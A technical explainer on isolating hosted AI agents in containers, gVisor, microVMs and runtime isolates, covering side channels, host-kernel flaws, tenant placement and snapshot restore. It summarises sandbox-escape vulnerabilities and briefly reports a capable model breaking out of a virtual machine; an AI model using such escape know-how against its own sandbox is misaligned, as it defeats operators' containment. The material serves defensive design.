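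Many cloud machines don't support nested virtualization, and Google's microVM sandboxes run only on machine types that do. For Kata on Google's cloud, Agent Sandbox's troubleshooting advice is to use Intel N2 machines and avoid E2 and AMD machines. AWS's 2024 guide to Kata used bare-metal instances, which require renting a whole physical server. gVisor works on most processors, including Arm, and Perot and Chen report that PicoClaw ran in it on a Raspberry Pi.

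*A Sandbox Service Built on Kata and PVM* (Wang, 2026) describes getting around the restriction with PVM, a modified version of KVM that runs virtual machines without the processor's virtualization features. Wang and Yu Hu demonstrated this at a conference in Japan using AWS's hosted Kubernetes. Each sandbox still has its own kernel, but software enforces the boundary instead of hardware. PVM also requires a modified host kernel, which some hosted Kubernetes services don't let customers install.

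AWS has removed the need for nesting in its own cloud with Nitro Sandboxes, which it launched on 9 November 2026 (Cross, 2026, *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation*). The customer's machine launches each sandbox and gives it some of the machine's processor time and memory, but the sandbox runs directly on AWS's Nitro hypervisor, beside that machine rather than inside it (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM*). AWS claims that this keeps computation and memory access close to full speed.

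InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) cites two limits of the design from AWS's documentation. A customer can run at most five sandboxes per virtual processor, so a machine with 16 virtual processors can hold at most 80 sandboxes. On machines whose cores each run two threads at once, the customer gets half the compute. Five sandboxes per processor is plenty for busy agents but might be too few for mostly idle agents that stay in memory.

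### In a language runtime

In the last kind of sandbox, code cannot make system calls. V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, can run many isolates in one process. Each isolate has its own variables and objects, and a script in one cannot refer to an object in another.

A script that tries to open `/workspace/settings.py` can't execute `openat`, because JavaScript has no instruction for it. It can only call functions that the platform supplies. If the platform supplies no function for opening files, the attempt ends in an ordinary error. If it does supply one, the platform's code determines what the script gets, which might be a database record that looks like a file.

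WebAssembly extends this idea to other languages. A developer compiles a program in C, Rust or another language into portable instructions, and a runtime translates these into instructions for the processor. The program gets a block of memory, and the runtime ensures that every read and write stays inside it. WASI defines standard functions for files. To open `settings.py`, the program must present a handle to a folder that the operator has granted it. The runtime checks that the path stays within this folder and then makes the host's `openat` call itself.

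Attackers target the runtime, especially its compiler. If an attacker can make the compiler omit a single check, the program can read memory outside its block. When several tenants share the process, the attacker may reach their data without any bug in the kernel. Leaks through the processor are also harder to stop inside a single process.

Isolates start in milliseconds and use a few megabytes each, because the process is already running. They need no special hardware. Computation runs at close to normal speed, and the speed of input and output depends on the platform's functions.

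Coding agents are hard to run in an isolate, which has no shell and can't start a compiler or run an ordinary Linux program. Python runs in WebAssembly, but packages that contain compiled code need a special build. The agent with the failing test needs the repository's own tools, most of which are built for Linux. Isolates suit agents that act through short scripts, such as one that calls three web services and combines the answers.

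### The figures side by side

The numbers below come from different machines and don't all measure the same thing. Entries without a source follow from the design.

| | Container | gVisor | Firecracker | Kata on Cloud Hypervisor | Isolate or WebAssembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code an attacker must defeat | Host kernel or container runtime | Sentry, then host kernel through a few calls | KVM; or device code, then host kernel through a few calls | KVM, Cloud Hypervisor or the file-sharing process | Language runtime and its compiler |
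| Start time | About 150 ms for Docker in 2017 (Unikraft) | Under 200 ms (Google Cloud) | Under 125 ms to boot (Firecracker) | 1–2 s for a Pod (Google Cloud) | Milliseconds |
| Memory overhead | Almost none | Low at first, grows with use | Under 5 MiB, plus the guest kernel | 130 MiB, plus a quarter of a core (Google Cloud) | A few megabytes |
| Input/output cost | None | High for many small file operations | Low if data is in guest memory, higher for disk reads | As Firecracker, plus messages for shared folders | Depends on the platform's functions |
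| Software | Almost any for Linux | Most for Linux | Almost any for Linux | Almost any for Linux | Only code built for the runtime |
| Hardware | Any | Most processors, including Arm | Hardware virtualization | Hardware virtualization | Any |
| GPU | Yes | Some NVIDIA models; also Google's TPUs | No | Possible, but not on Google's service | Only through the platform's functions |

Start times matter less on platforms that restore sessions from snapshots.

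### Is a microVM safer than gVisor?

Few people defend ordinary containers as a barrier between hostile tenants, and isolates can't run what coding agents need, so most agent platforms have to choose between gVisor and a microVM.

Google created gVisor and now offers both gVisor and microVMs. It states in its documentation that microVMs provide stronger isolation because code runs in a dedicated virtual machine. This carries some weight because Google has no obvious reason to understate the security of its own software, but it is a judgment about the design, and Google gives no measurement there to support it.

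Unikraft, which sells a platform based on virtual machines, tries to measure the difference by counting the lines of code each platform has to trust. It estimates 200,000 to 250,000 for a hypervisor such as KVM, about 40 million for a container that relies on the whole Linux kernel, and about 47 million for an isolate. Unikraft calls these numbers rough, and they favour its product in two ways. Most of the 40 million lines are drivers and code for other processors, which any one machine never loads. KVM is also part of the Linux kernel, so a bug in it can still compromise the whole host.

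Unikraft's comparison also leaves out gVisor. gVisor's tenants can't reach the host's 40 million lines of code directly. They interact with the Sentry, through which they can reach only a limited set of the host's functions.

Unikraft also argues that if an isolate runs inside a container inside a virtual machine, you need to trust only the hypervisor. This is true if each virtual machine belongs to one tenant. If ten tenants have isolates in the same virtual machine, only the isolates separate them. Similarly, when tenants share a rented cloud machine running gVisor, the cloud's hypervisor protects other cloud customers, but only gVisor separates the tenants from each other.

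gVisor's defenders rely partly on its language. Go checks that a program stays within the bounds of its data and doesn't reuse memory it has released, and mistakes of these kinds account for many attacks on kernels, which programmers mostly write in C. This is a strong argument against ordinary containers. It is weaker against microVMs, because Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor use Rust, which has similar protections. The guest kernel is in C, but the design already assumes that an attacker controls it. The C code that matters in a microVM is KVM, and in gVisor it is the part of the host kernel that the Sentry uses.

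*Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) measured how much of the host kernel each one uses by running the same workloads in containers, gVisor and Firecracker and recording which lines of kernel code executed. Both gVisor and Firecracker executed substantially more kernel code than ordinary Linux processes did, even though each is meant to move work out of the host kernel. This weakens any claim that a small interface means little kernel code behind it. The two may still be safer than containers, because an attacker has much less control over the calls that gVisor's Sentry or Firecracker makes on the attacker's behalf. Both programs have also changed a good deal since 2020.

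The strongest evidence would be a proof, and AWS has gone furthest toward providing one. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi describes formally verifying the Nitro System's hypervisor, which means proving mathematically that its code meets a specification. Such a proof covers only the code and properties that the engineers specify, and it doesn't carry over to KVM, which Firecracker depends on outside Nitro.

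Both sides also cite experience. Anthropic trusted gVisor because it had withstood capable attackers for years, and Vaughan-Nichols trusts Nitro because AWS has run it since 2017. An operator can't tell from either argument which is harder to break.

On balance, microVMs are the better design for tenants who may be hostile, mainly because an attacker can fully compromise the guest kernel without exposing the host. This advantage is greatest when the microVM has a plain virtual disk and few devices, and it shrinks with every folder or service the host shares with it. Google warns that storage drivers run outside both kinds of sandbox, often with high privileges, and that a flaw in a driver can compromise the whole machine. The best reason to use gVisor is that it provides two layers of protection on machines that can't run microVMs, where the realistic alternative is often a plain container.

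### When the sandbox needs a GPU

Most hosted agents don't need a GPU in the sandbox, because the model runs on other servers. An agent that trains a small model or processes video does need one, and GPUs are awkward to isolate. A GPU's driver, the program that controls it, is large and runs in the host kernel. Applications send the driver complicated requests, whose format the manufacturer can change with each driver version.

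An ordinary container sends these requests straight to the host's driver. It runs at full speed, but an attacker can target the driver and the tools that connect the GPU to the container, as well as the kernel. Unikraft's list of container escapes includes a flaw in NVIDIA's toolkit that an attacker could exploit with a three-line build file.

gVisor forwards GPU requests to the host's driver after checking that it recognizes them. This is why Google supports only certain GPU models and driver versions, and only programs that use CUDA, NVIDIA's system for general computing. Forwarding keeps the Linux kernel protected, but Google states that gVisor doesn't mitigate all flaws in NVIDIA's driver. It also tells customers not to let several sandboxed Pods take turns on one GPU, because the GPU doesn't fully isolate them from each other. Within these limits it works. Perot and Chen served models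 to their three agents from a machine with eight NVIDIA L4 GPUs, with the model server in gVisor.

A microVM can in principle use a GPU through passthrough, in which the host gives the guest direct control of the device. The guest runs its own driver, so the host kernel no longer has to run one for the tenant. But each sandbox occupies an entire GPU, or a slice that the hardware can separate, and the microVM program has to support passthrough. Northflank, which sells sandboxes, says Firecracker doesn't. Nitro Sandboxes also lack GPU passthrough, and Google's microVMs support neither GPUs nor TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

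Support elsewhere is patchy. Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Discover* lists NVIDIA's H100 for its VM-isolated containers as a technology preview on physical servers and a developer preview on Azure, with no support on AWS or Google Cloud. Northflank says on one page that it passes GPUs through to microVMs where nested virtualization is available, and on another that it uses gVisor for its GPU sandboxes. A customer who needs a GPU behind a hardware boundary would have to ask which applies to the machine on offer.

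AWS announced in November, in its *Week in Review*, that Lambda functions can run on GPUs. InfoQ's *AWS Lambda Now Runs GPU Inference with 48 Concurrent Invocations* (2026) reports that up to 48 requests share one model on each GPU. This is efficient for serving one company's model, but it doesn't isolate unrelated tenants, since all the requests pass through the same copy of the model.

### Which services use which

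Amazon has built most heavily on virtual machines. Its Lambda functions run in Firecracker and handle more than 15 trillion calls a month, according to Firecracker's home page. Lambda MicroVMs, a newer service for longer sessions, gives each session its own Firecracker machine. Nitro Sandboxes provide a similar boundary for customers who run their own Kubernetes clusters on AWS. Their isolated mode protects the host and its other workloads from a sandbox. Their confidential mode also protects the sandbox from the host's administrators, and AWS's key service can withhold decryption keys until the hypervisor proves which code is running. However, AWS Labs' example design for agent sandboxes on Kubernetes uses gVisor.

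Google relies mainly on gVisor, which is on by default in GKE's automated mode. Google Cloud says its hosted Agent Sandbox is intended primarily for hardened runtimes like gVisor. GKE customers can choose microVMs if their machines support nested virtualization.

Microsoft uses virtual machines. Its Kubernetes service combines Kata and Cloud Hypervisor with Hyper-V, Microsoft's own hypervisor. Microsoft describes the Pod's virtual machine as the boundary of the workload. InfoQ (2026) reports that the code-running sessions in Azure Container Apps also use Hyper-V.

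Among the smaller providers, Docker's hosted sandboxes for coding agents use microVMs, according to InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026). Northflank lists E2B, Vercel Sandbox and Fly.io's Sprites as Firecracker users, though it competes with all three. InfoQ describes Cloudflare's sandboxes as containers, with V8 isolates for lighter work. The label "container" can be misleading because it may describe only how customers package their software. AWS's Fargate, for example, runs customers' containers inside virtual machines.

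Agent Substrate's workers usually run on rented cloud machines, so an operator who prefers its microVMs to gVisor first has to find machines that can run them.

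## What tenants on one machine still share

A microVM keeps a tenant's code away from the host's files and most of its kernel. But microVMs on the same host still share its processor, memory chips, disk, network card, and kernel or hypervisor, as do gVisor sandboxes and containers. On a platform that suspends idle sessions, tenants also use the same workers at different times.

### Leaks through the processor

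A processor keeps recently used data in caches, which are small stores of fast memory. It also predicts what a program will do next and starts that work early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched stays in the caches. A program cannot read these traces directly, but it can time its own memory accesses, and a neighbour's activity changes those times. This kind of indirect leak is called a side channel.

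The simplest attacks use only the caches to infer which memory another tenant has touched, which can be enough to work out an encryption key. Spectre attacks manipulate the processor's predictions so that the victim's own code briefly handles secret data and leaves a trace of it. Microarchitectural data sampling (MDS) attacks read leftover data from small buffers inside a processor core. Spectre and MDS are most dangerous when attacker and victim run on the same core at the same time, which is possible with simultaneous multithreading (SMT), where a core runs two threads at once.

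AWS's designers listed microarchitectural attacks among those Firecracker should withstand. *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms* (Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues, 2023) tested known attacks inside and outside Firecracker's microVMs and found that the microVM itself added almost no protection. The defences that worked came from the host and guest kernels and the processor's firmware. One MDS variant worked inside a microVM but not outside it, and AWS's set-up advice didn't mention the kernel setting that stops it. When two tenants took turns on a core, some Spectre variants leaked data even with SMT off and all the recommended defences on. AWS replied that extra measures protected its own services, but it agreed that Firecracker alone can't prevent these leaks and planned to update its advice.

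Those results apply to the processors and kernels of 2023, but the dependence on the host remains. According to Firecracker's introduction, several tenants can use it safely only if the Linux host is well configured. The recommended configuration turns SMT off, and Weissman and colleagues put the resulting loss at up to 30% of a processor's computing power. With a 30% loss, an operator would need 43% more machines to do the same work. AWS Lambda runs with SMT off. Flatcar, a Linux distribution for container hosts, has an option to turn SMT off only where a known flaw requires it. This saves capacity on newer processors but doesn't protect against undiscovered flaws.

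Cloud companies that rent out long-lived virtual machines can also protect tenants by reserving cores for each one. This suits an agent that compiles code for ten minutes, but it is wasteful for one that wakes to run a 10-millisecond command, because the reserved core sits idle afterwards while other tenants wait.

In 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, a Spectre attack that got around existing defences. Those defences stopped a guest from manipulating the processor's predictions in the host's kernel, but not in the ordinary host program that operates the virtual machine, which in this attack was QEMU. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes a second on an AMD Zen 4 processor, and took 1,092 seconds (about 18 minutes) to find and copy a disk encryption key. A gigabyte would take about a year at that rate, so such a leak threatens keys and passwords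 more than whole repositories. Each virtual machine has its own copy of QEMU, so the secrets in it belong mostly to the platform.

The Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* page lists AMD's Zen processors and several Intel generations as affected. Linux now clears the processor's predictions before control passes from the guest to the host program. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* puts the typical slowdown at about 1%, but it depends on how often the guest needs the host. In a kernel developer's measurements, carried by LWN, full clearing slowed network transfers between guest and host by 10–12.5%. A lighter method, sufficient for some Intel processors, slowed them by at most 1.5% in the same tests. An agent that downloads hundreds of packages would therefore slow down more than one that calculates in memory.

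Under scale-to-zero, a session that wakes for five seconds gives a neighbour little time to extract anything through a slow leak. But an attacker who keeps a session awake on one host can try again with each new tenant that arrives.

### Why merging identical memory saves money and leaks information

Many sandboxes on a host hold the same data in memory. If 100 sandboxes each load the same 200 MB of Python and system libraries, separate copies take 20 GB, while a single shared copy takes 200 MB.

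Linux can find such duplicates with a feature called kernel same-page merging. The kernel scans memory in small blocks called pages, keeps one copy of each set of identical pages, and points all the owners to it. When an owner tries to change a shared page, the kernel first gives that owner a private copy, so no tenant can alter another's data.

Making that copy takes longer than an ordinary write, so a tenant that notices a delay when writing to its own memory can learn that someone else on the host held an identical page. That may reveal which version of a program a neighbour runs, or confirm a guess about a document. Shared pages also make cache attacks more precise, because when two tenants use the same physical copy of a library, one can detect which parts the other has just used.

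Firecracker's recommended configuration turns page merging off. The host then needs memory for every copy, so fewer sandboxes fit on each machine. A compromise is to share pages only among one tenant's sessions. If the 100 sandboxes belong to 20 tenants with five each, the libraries take 4 GB. The same reasoning applies to sandboxes restored from one golden snapshot, since the host can let them all read the same in-memory copy of the snapshot file without scanning for duplicate pages.

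Ordinary containers also share the host kernel's page cache, which holds copies of recently read files. In April 2026 a kernel flaw named Copy Fail let programs corrupt these copies. Daytona (2026), which sells sandboxes for agents, stressed that the flaw left data on disk intact. But two tenants whose containers use the same software image may run the same cached programs, so a change made by one could take effect for the other. E2B, a competitor that uses microVMs and says the flaw didn't affect it, reasonably tells customers of container platforms to ask whether one tenant could have affected another this way before the patch.

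### Noisy neighbours

A tenant can also harm others without learning anything about them. A build that reads the disk as fast as it can will slow down every other session on the host. If a sandbox without a memory limit uses up the host's memory, the kernel starts killing processes, which may belong to another tenant.

The usual defence is to limit each sandbox's processor time, memory, and disk and network traffic. Weissman and colleagues point out that Firecracker comes without any particular limits, so the operator has to set them. Firecracker does make the disk and network limits easy to enforce, because all of a microVM's disk and network traffic passes through the Firecracker program. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) explains that the program can slow this traffic down in software.

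Suppose a disk can handle 340,000 small reads a second and 20 sessions are active. A fixed limit of 17,000 reads a second each guarantees every session an equal share. But if 19 sessions are waiting for the model, the other one still gets only a twentieth of the disk's read capacity. Limits that allow short bursts waste less capacity, but sessions may slow down when several burst at once.

Suspending and resuming sessions also creates bursts of network traffic. Downloading a 500 MB session snapshot over a host's 25-gigabit network link takes at least 0.16 seconds. If 20 such sessions wake at once on the same host, the downloads take at least 3.2 seconds in total, however fast each sandbox can start.

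Ordinary limits don't cover the processor's shared cache or the connection between processor and memory. Some server processors can divide these among tenants, but each tenant then has a smaller cache even when the others are idle. Limits also give some protection against side channels. Weissman and colleagues suggest that a memory limit could hinder certain cache attacks, and that a processor-time limit could stop an attacker from slowing a victim to make its timing easier to measure.

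### Flaws in the host's kernel

Vercel, a cloud company, runs each customer's sandbox in its own Firecracker microVM on physical servers, and in 2026 it invited researchers to break out. Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found a flaw in the host kernel's networking code that let code in a microVM read the host's memory in small pieces. Vercel confirmed that this worked in its live service. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that Yibelo also took control of a host and crashed one, along with every sandbox on it, but only on test machines set up to match Vercel's. In November pwn.ai published a demonstration of how to take over a Firecracker host. Vercel says nobody in the challenge showed that they had read a customer's files or secrets.

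The microVM itself didn't fail, but a guest's network packets leave through the host, so the host's kernel processes data that the tenant has composed. A microVM therefore exposes more than KVM and its own device code. gVisor's packets also leave through the host kernel, but its Sentry normally builds them, so the tenant has less control over their exact form. That is a reason to expect fewer such flaws, but it doesn't rule them out.

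Other flaws appeared in the same weeks. The Hacker News' *AI-Found Linux Kernel Flaw Gives Local Users Root* (2026) describes one that, in certain set-ups, lets a guest take over the QEMU process on the host. KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312*, from November, covers a KVM flaw that exposes host memory on AMD machines. This flaw affects only hosts with nested virtualization turned on, the feature that lets customers run microVMs inside rented machines.

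AI has made such flaws much cheaper to find. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that in one run, the company's system found 948 flaws in Linux that let an ordinary program take full control of the kernel, and drafted a patch for each. The run cost $1.2 million. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) puts the price of each flaw, with a working exploit, at about $1,280. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) describes a separate test in which a capable model broke out of an ordinary virtual machine.

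The 948 flaws are a strong argument against separating tenants with plain containers. In a microVM, the same flaw usually gives an attacker only the guest kernel. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) ran the same Python job in five products and counted the kinds of system call that reached the host. The count was 62 for a container, 41 for gVisor and 13 for Firecracker. Fewer kinds of call give an attacker fewer places to look for a flaw, although Vercel's case shows that one may be enough.

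Replit's experience in October was better than Vercel's. Chávez writes that Replit relied on its existing isolation and also patched affected tools and added firewall protection centrally, so its customers had less to fix themselves. Vercel's result is stronger evidence about how well isolation works, because Vercel paid outsiders to attack a live service and published what they found.

### How quickly operators patch

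Once a flaw is public, operators have to install the fix before somebody exploits the flaw, but sometimes a flaw becomes public before a fix exists. On 22 October, Slashdot's *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List* (2026) reported that a security team had apparently sent unpatched flaws to a public list by mistake. Four days later, Mascellino's *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (2026) reported a working exploit for a flaw that had no fix in the kernel yet.

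Even after a flaw is fixed in the main version of Linux, an operator may have to wait for its distribution to package the fix. CircleCI (2026), which runs customers' software tests, built its own kernel instead. It began rolling that kernel out on 25 July, three days after a kernel flaw became public, although its own tests had failed to exploit the flaw on its machines. *Protecting our hubs against the Dirty Frag kernel exploit* describes how 2i2c, a smaller operator that hosts notebooks for researchers, blocked the kernel features that the exploit needed when it had no patched system image from AWS. Blocking features is quick, but it works only if no customer needs them.

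During Copy Fail, Daytona paused new sign-ups until it had patched every host. A pause keeps out attackers who would open an account just to use the flaw, but not those who already have one. The company also loses new business while it patches.

The sandbox software needs patches too. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that its developers usually had a fix ready on the day they announced a flaw. Products built on that software were often much slower to adopt fixes, with delays from zero to more than 471 days, because many stay on a fixed version until somebody changes it. The self-hosted version of E2B had defaulted to the same Firecracker release for 399 days. An operator's update policy may therefore matter as much as the choice between gVisor and a microVM. The study assumed a single operator running untrusted code on its own machines, and it excluded side channels and attacks between tenants.

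Installing a new host kernel normally requires a restart. Scale-to-zero improves security here because the operator can suspend a host's sessions first, while a platform that keeps sessions running must interrupt them or postpone the patch. If an operator with 100 hosts restarts ten at a time and each restart takes ten minutes, the fleet is patched in 100 minutes and needs about 10% spare capacity during that time. Restarting a host doesn't update old software inside the session snapshots.

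### Taking over another tenant's worker

A worker can still contain traces of its last session when the next one starts, such as temporary files, a process that is still running, or an open network connection. A web server's reply to the previous tenant may arrive after the address has passed to another tenant.

Deleting the whole sandbox removes most of this, because its processes end and Linux blanks memory before another program can use it. Anything the platform stored outside the sandbox needs separate cleaning. In Agent Substrate, that could include downloaded snapshot files, logs, certificates, and connections held by the worker's helper program. Cleaning delays the worker's return to the pool, but the delay should be short because the next session needs a new sandbox anyway.

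If an attacker has escaped from the sandbox into the worker, cleaning fails because the attacker controls the program that does it, and every later tenant on that worker would be exposed. An operator can limit the damage by replacing each worker's Pod after a set number of sessions. At the 500 resumes a second that Agent Substrate's developers report, a new Pod for every session would mean 500 Pod starts a second, the load the system was built to avoid. Replacing Pods after 100 sessions would need only five a second. An attacker could then remain in a worker for at most 100 sessions, but a worker with several active actors has to suspend them all before it is replaced.

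Once an attacker controls the host's kernel, starting a new Pod does not help. The operator has to replace the machine and everything it had access to.

### Who may share a host

Every form of isolation leaves tenants on one machine sharing something, so an operator also has to decide which tenants may run on the same machine. The simplest rule is to allow any combination. This fills machines best and lets an idle session wake wherever there is room. It also gives a session different neighbours each time it wakes.

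Suppose a platform has 1,000 tenants, and each time a session resumes, the platform places it at random beside sessions of 19 other tenants. The chance that one particular tenant is not among them is 1 − 19/999, or about 98.1%. After 50 resumes, the chance that this tenant has never been a neighbour is 0.981^50, or about 38%. The session would therefore have run beside about 62% of the other 999 tenants, or about 620.

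If one of the 999 is an attacker, the session has a 62% chance of having shared a host with them. If the attacker holds ten of the accounts, the chance that the session has shared a host with at least one of them is above 99.99%. In practice, neighbours also come and go while a session is awake, which raises these chances. A few large tenants filling most of the places would lower them. Sharing a host does no harm unless the attacker also has a working leak or escape.

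Giving each tenant its own host leaves it with no neighbours. Suppose the 1,000 tenants have 2,000 active sessions, spread at random, and each host has room for 20. The sessions could fit on 100 shared hosts. But about 865 tenants would have at least one active session, so separate hosts would require about 865 machines, most of them nearly empty. Smaller rented machines would reduce the waste, but they are usually virtual, so tenants may still share a physical processor with one another or with the cloud company's other customers.

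A tenant whose sessions are all asleep has no host under this rule. Its first request has to wait for a machine unless the operator keeps unassigned spares. The operator can reassign a machine to another tenant but should first restart it from a clean image, which takes far longer than cleaning a worker.

As a compromise, the operator can divide the tenants into fixed groups. With 50 groups of 20, a session never shares a machine with more than 19 other tenants, however often it wakes. Each group would have about 40 active sessions, which fit on two hosts, and a third host would nearly always cover the peaks. The 50 groups would therefore need 150 machines, against slightly more than 100 for a fully shared pool with room for peaks. But an attacker would have the same 19 neighbours for months, and so more time to exploit a slow leak. Operators can reduce this risk by grouping new and free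 accounts together, away from established customers.

Giving each tenant its own cluster also separates the control plane. A routing error or an outdated database record then can't send one company's message to another company's agent, and an attacker who breaks into a control plane finds only one tenant's sessions. But the operator has to run and update up to 1,000 control planes, each with its own database and router.

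| Placement rule | Other tenants met in 50 resumes | Shared by tenants | Machines for 2,000 active sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any tenants together | About 620 | Host and control plane | About 100 |
| Fixed groups of 20 tenants | At most 19 | Host within the group; control plane | About 150 |
| One tenant per host | None | Control plane, and possibly the physical processor | About 865 |
| One tenant per cluster | None | Possibly the physical processor | About 865, plus the control planes |

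Fixed groups seem the best default for most platforms with many small customers, because they remove nearly all the unnecessary contact between tenants with about 50% more machines. A bank with hundreds of active agents can fill its own hosts, so it loses little by not sharing them.

In Agent Substrate, an operator can apply any of these rules through worker pools, but also has to reserve machines for each pool and tell Kubernetes to keep other Pods off them. Otherwise, Kubernetes may start Pods from two pools on the same machine.

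## Saving and restoring a running sandbox

However an operator groups its tenants, a session suspended on one worker may resume on another, in which case the platform has to move its state there. For example, the coding agent's user might go to lunch, leaving a sandbox that contains a cloned repository, some newly installed packages, a development server waiting for requests, and a Python session with a data set loaded. An hour later the user expects to find all of this intact, even though the sandbox will resume on whichever machine has room.

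### Suspending and resuming, step by step

The platform first holds back new requests and pauses the sandbox so nothing changes during the copy. For a microVM, the program that runs it stops the virtual processors. In gVisor, the Sentry interrupts every thread. The development server and the Python session stop wherever they are, without warning.

Next, the platform records the processor state, which includes the address of each thread's next instruction. A microVM also has virtual devices, so the platform completes any outstanding disk requests and records each device's settings. These records take up very little space.

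Memory and disk make up nearly the whole snapshot. The platform writes the memory to a file, but it needs to save only the disk changes made during the session, because every host can get the original software image. Both copies must come from the same moment. According to *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026), if the files are older than the memory, programs hold the contents of files that no longer exist on disk, and if the memory is older, programs continue from an earlier point with files that have since changed. Firecracker's own snapshots cover memory but not the disk, so a platform built on it has to save the disk separately and make sure it matches the memory.

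Once the upload is complete, the platform destroys the sandbox and frees its place on the worker.

To resume the session, a worker prepares an empty sandbox with a network connection, attaches the disk, and loads the processor and device state. It then either copies in all the memory or sets it up to load as needed. When the worker starts the processors, each thread continues with its next instruction.

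Saving can take longer than restoring. In tests by Dong and colleagues, E2B's software took 1.07 seconds to save a sandbox and 0.42 seconds to restore it. CubeSandbox, another system based on virtual machines, took 0.84 seconds to save and 0.64 seconds to restore. E2B estimates that a save takes about four seconds per GiB of memory. A slow save does little harm while the user is away, but it keeps the worker occupied, and a message that arrives during the save has to wait for it to finish and then for the restore.

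A platform can also take a snapshot without putting the session to sleep. According to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), E2B briefly pauses the sandbox, copies its files and memory, and lets it continue. This could protect a session that runs for hours without a break, because a crash would erase only the work done since the last snapshot.

### What an agent loses at each depth

Baeke lists three types of snapshot in Agent Substrate: volumes only, volumes plus the file system, and volumes plus the file system and memory. A volume is a folder that the operator attaches to the sandbox and that exists independently of it. The rest of the file system consists of files from the software image and whatever the session has installed or changed.

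| Depth | What the coding agent keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Volumes only | The repository, if it is on a volume | Installed packages, files elsewhere, all running programs |
| Volumes and file system | The repository, packages and all other files | The development server, the Python session and its loaded data |
| Volumes, file system and memory | All of these, with programs still running | Network connections and GPU contents |

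*READIE* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much faster a sandbox starts when more of its state has been saved. In tests with 1,535 data-science scripts, gVisor sandboxes took about 17 seconds on average to become ready when they had to install and load each script's packages. They took about 4.9 seconds when the packages were already on disk, and about 0.54 seconds when restored from a memory snapshot with the packages already loaded.

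Restoring a sandbox takes longer if the agent has to rebuild its running programs by repeating its earlier commands. In Dong and colleagues' tests on coding tasks, such a restore took 14.2 seconds. Copying the files took 4% of that time, restarting the agent and reloading its indexes took 45%, and repeating the commands took 51%.

However, many coding agents wouldn't need to repeat anything. If the harness runs outside the sandbox and every command finishes before the suspend, the files contain nearly everything that matters, because the next command starts its own processes. Leaving out the memory then avoids most of the work of taking a snapshot, since each step in those coding tasks changed on average about 12% of the memory but only 0.005% of the file system. A snapshot of files alone can also move to a different kind of processor or a newer version of the sandbox software, which may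 be impossible for a memory snapshot.

An operator who saves the disk but not the memory should first let programs write out unsaved data. Otherwise the saved disk will look as it would after a power failure. A good database can recover from that, but a half-written notebook may not. Saving the memory too is worthwhile for agents that keep important state in a running process, as Baeke's agent does with its conversation.

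### How gVisor and microVM snapshots differ

gVisor's Sentry acts as the sandbox's kernel, so it has records of every process, open file and block of memory in use. A checkpoint saves these records and the contents of the memory. On restore, a new Sentry rebuilds the records and reopens the files.

To snapshot a microVM, the program that runs it saves the state of its virtual processors and devices, along with all of the guest's memory, without interpreting any of it. That memory includes the guest kernel, its cached copies of files, and space that no program is using.

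The gVisor snapshot should therefore be smaller for the same session, but Firecracker can start a microVM before its memory has loaded by mapping the snapshot file into the guest. In *TRENV-X*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) rejected gVisor for their own system partly because of the overhead of copying memory during a restore. gVisor now also has an option to load memory in the background while programs run.

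Some microVMs take longer to start. In the same work, the standard version of Cloud Hypervisor copied all the memory first and took between 770 and 1,700 milliseconds. Machines with 4 GB of memory were slower than those with 2 GB. Agent Substrate runs its microVMs on Kata and Cloud Hypervisor, so an operator who chooses them should measure resume times before relying on the project's figure of 500 milliseconds. Huang and colleagues also found that Kata had no built-in way to save and restore microVMs, so Agent Substrate's developers presumably had to add one.

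A memory snapshot must be restored on a compatible processor. Many programs check at start-up which special instructions the processor has, then choose the fastest version of their code. A restored program doesn't repeat the check, so it crashes if it tries to use an instruction the new machine lacks. Operators avoid this by using one type of processor in each pool of machines or by hiding newer processor features from the sandbox.

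### How long a resume takes

The time from the wake-up order to finished work has three parts besides the work itself:

resume time = fixed set-up + (bytes loaded before work can start ÷ bandwidth) + (later page faults × time per fault)

A page fault occurs when a program uses a page of memory that the host hasn't loaded yet. The processor interrupts the program, which can't continue until the host loads the page.

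The set-up, which includes creating the sandbox and connecting it to the platform, took 0.32 seconds in the gVisor tests by Sivaraman and colleagues. *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (Ustiugov, Petrov and colleagues, 2021) reports that loading the state of a Firecracker microVM and reconnecting to it took between 0.16 and 0.32 seconds.

Suppose a session has 2 GiB of memory and the host can download 10 gigabits a second. Loading all the memory before starting takes about 1.7 seconds. If the session can start with a 150 MB working set, loading takes about 0.12 seconds. With 0.3 seconds of set-up, the totals are 2.0 and 0.42 seconds, plus any later page faults. With the same set-up time, Agent Substrate's promise of under 500 milliseconds leaves 0.2 seconds for loading, enough for 250 MB. The promise is therefore plausible for a small session, but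 a large session can meet it only if most of its memory is loaded later or is already on the host.

The bandwidth in the formula is that of the slowest stage, which may not be the network. In the gVisor tests, the snapshots were already on the host, yet each additional megabyte added 3.1 milliseconds to the restore. That is about 320 MB a second, roughly a quarter of what a 10-gigabit link can deliver, so a faster network wouldn't have helped. Compression reduces the bytes to transfer, but the host then needs time to unpack them.

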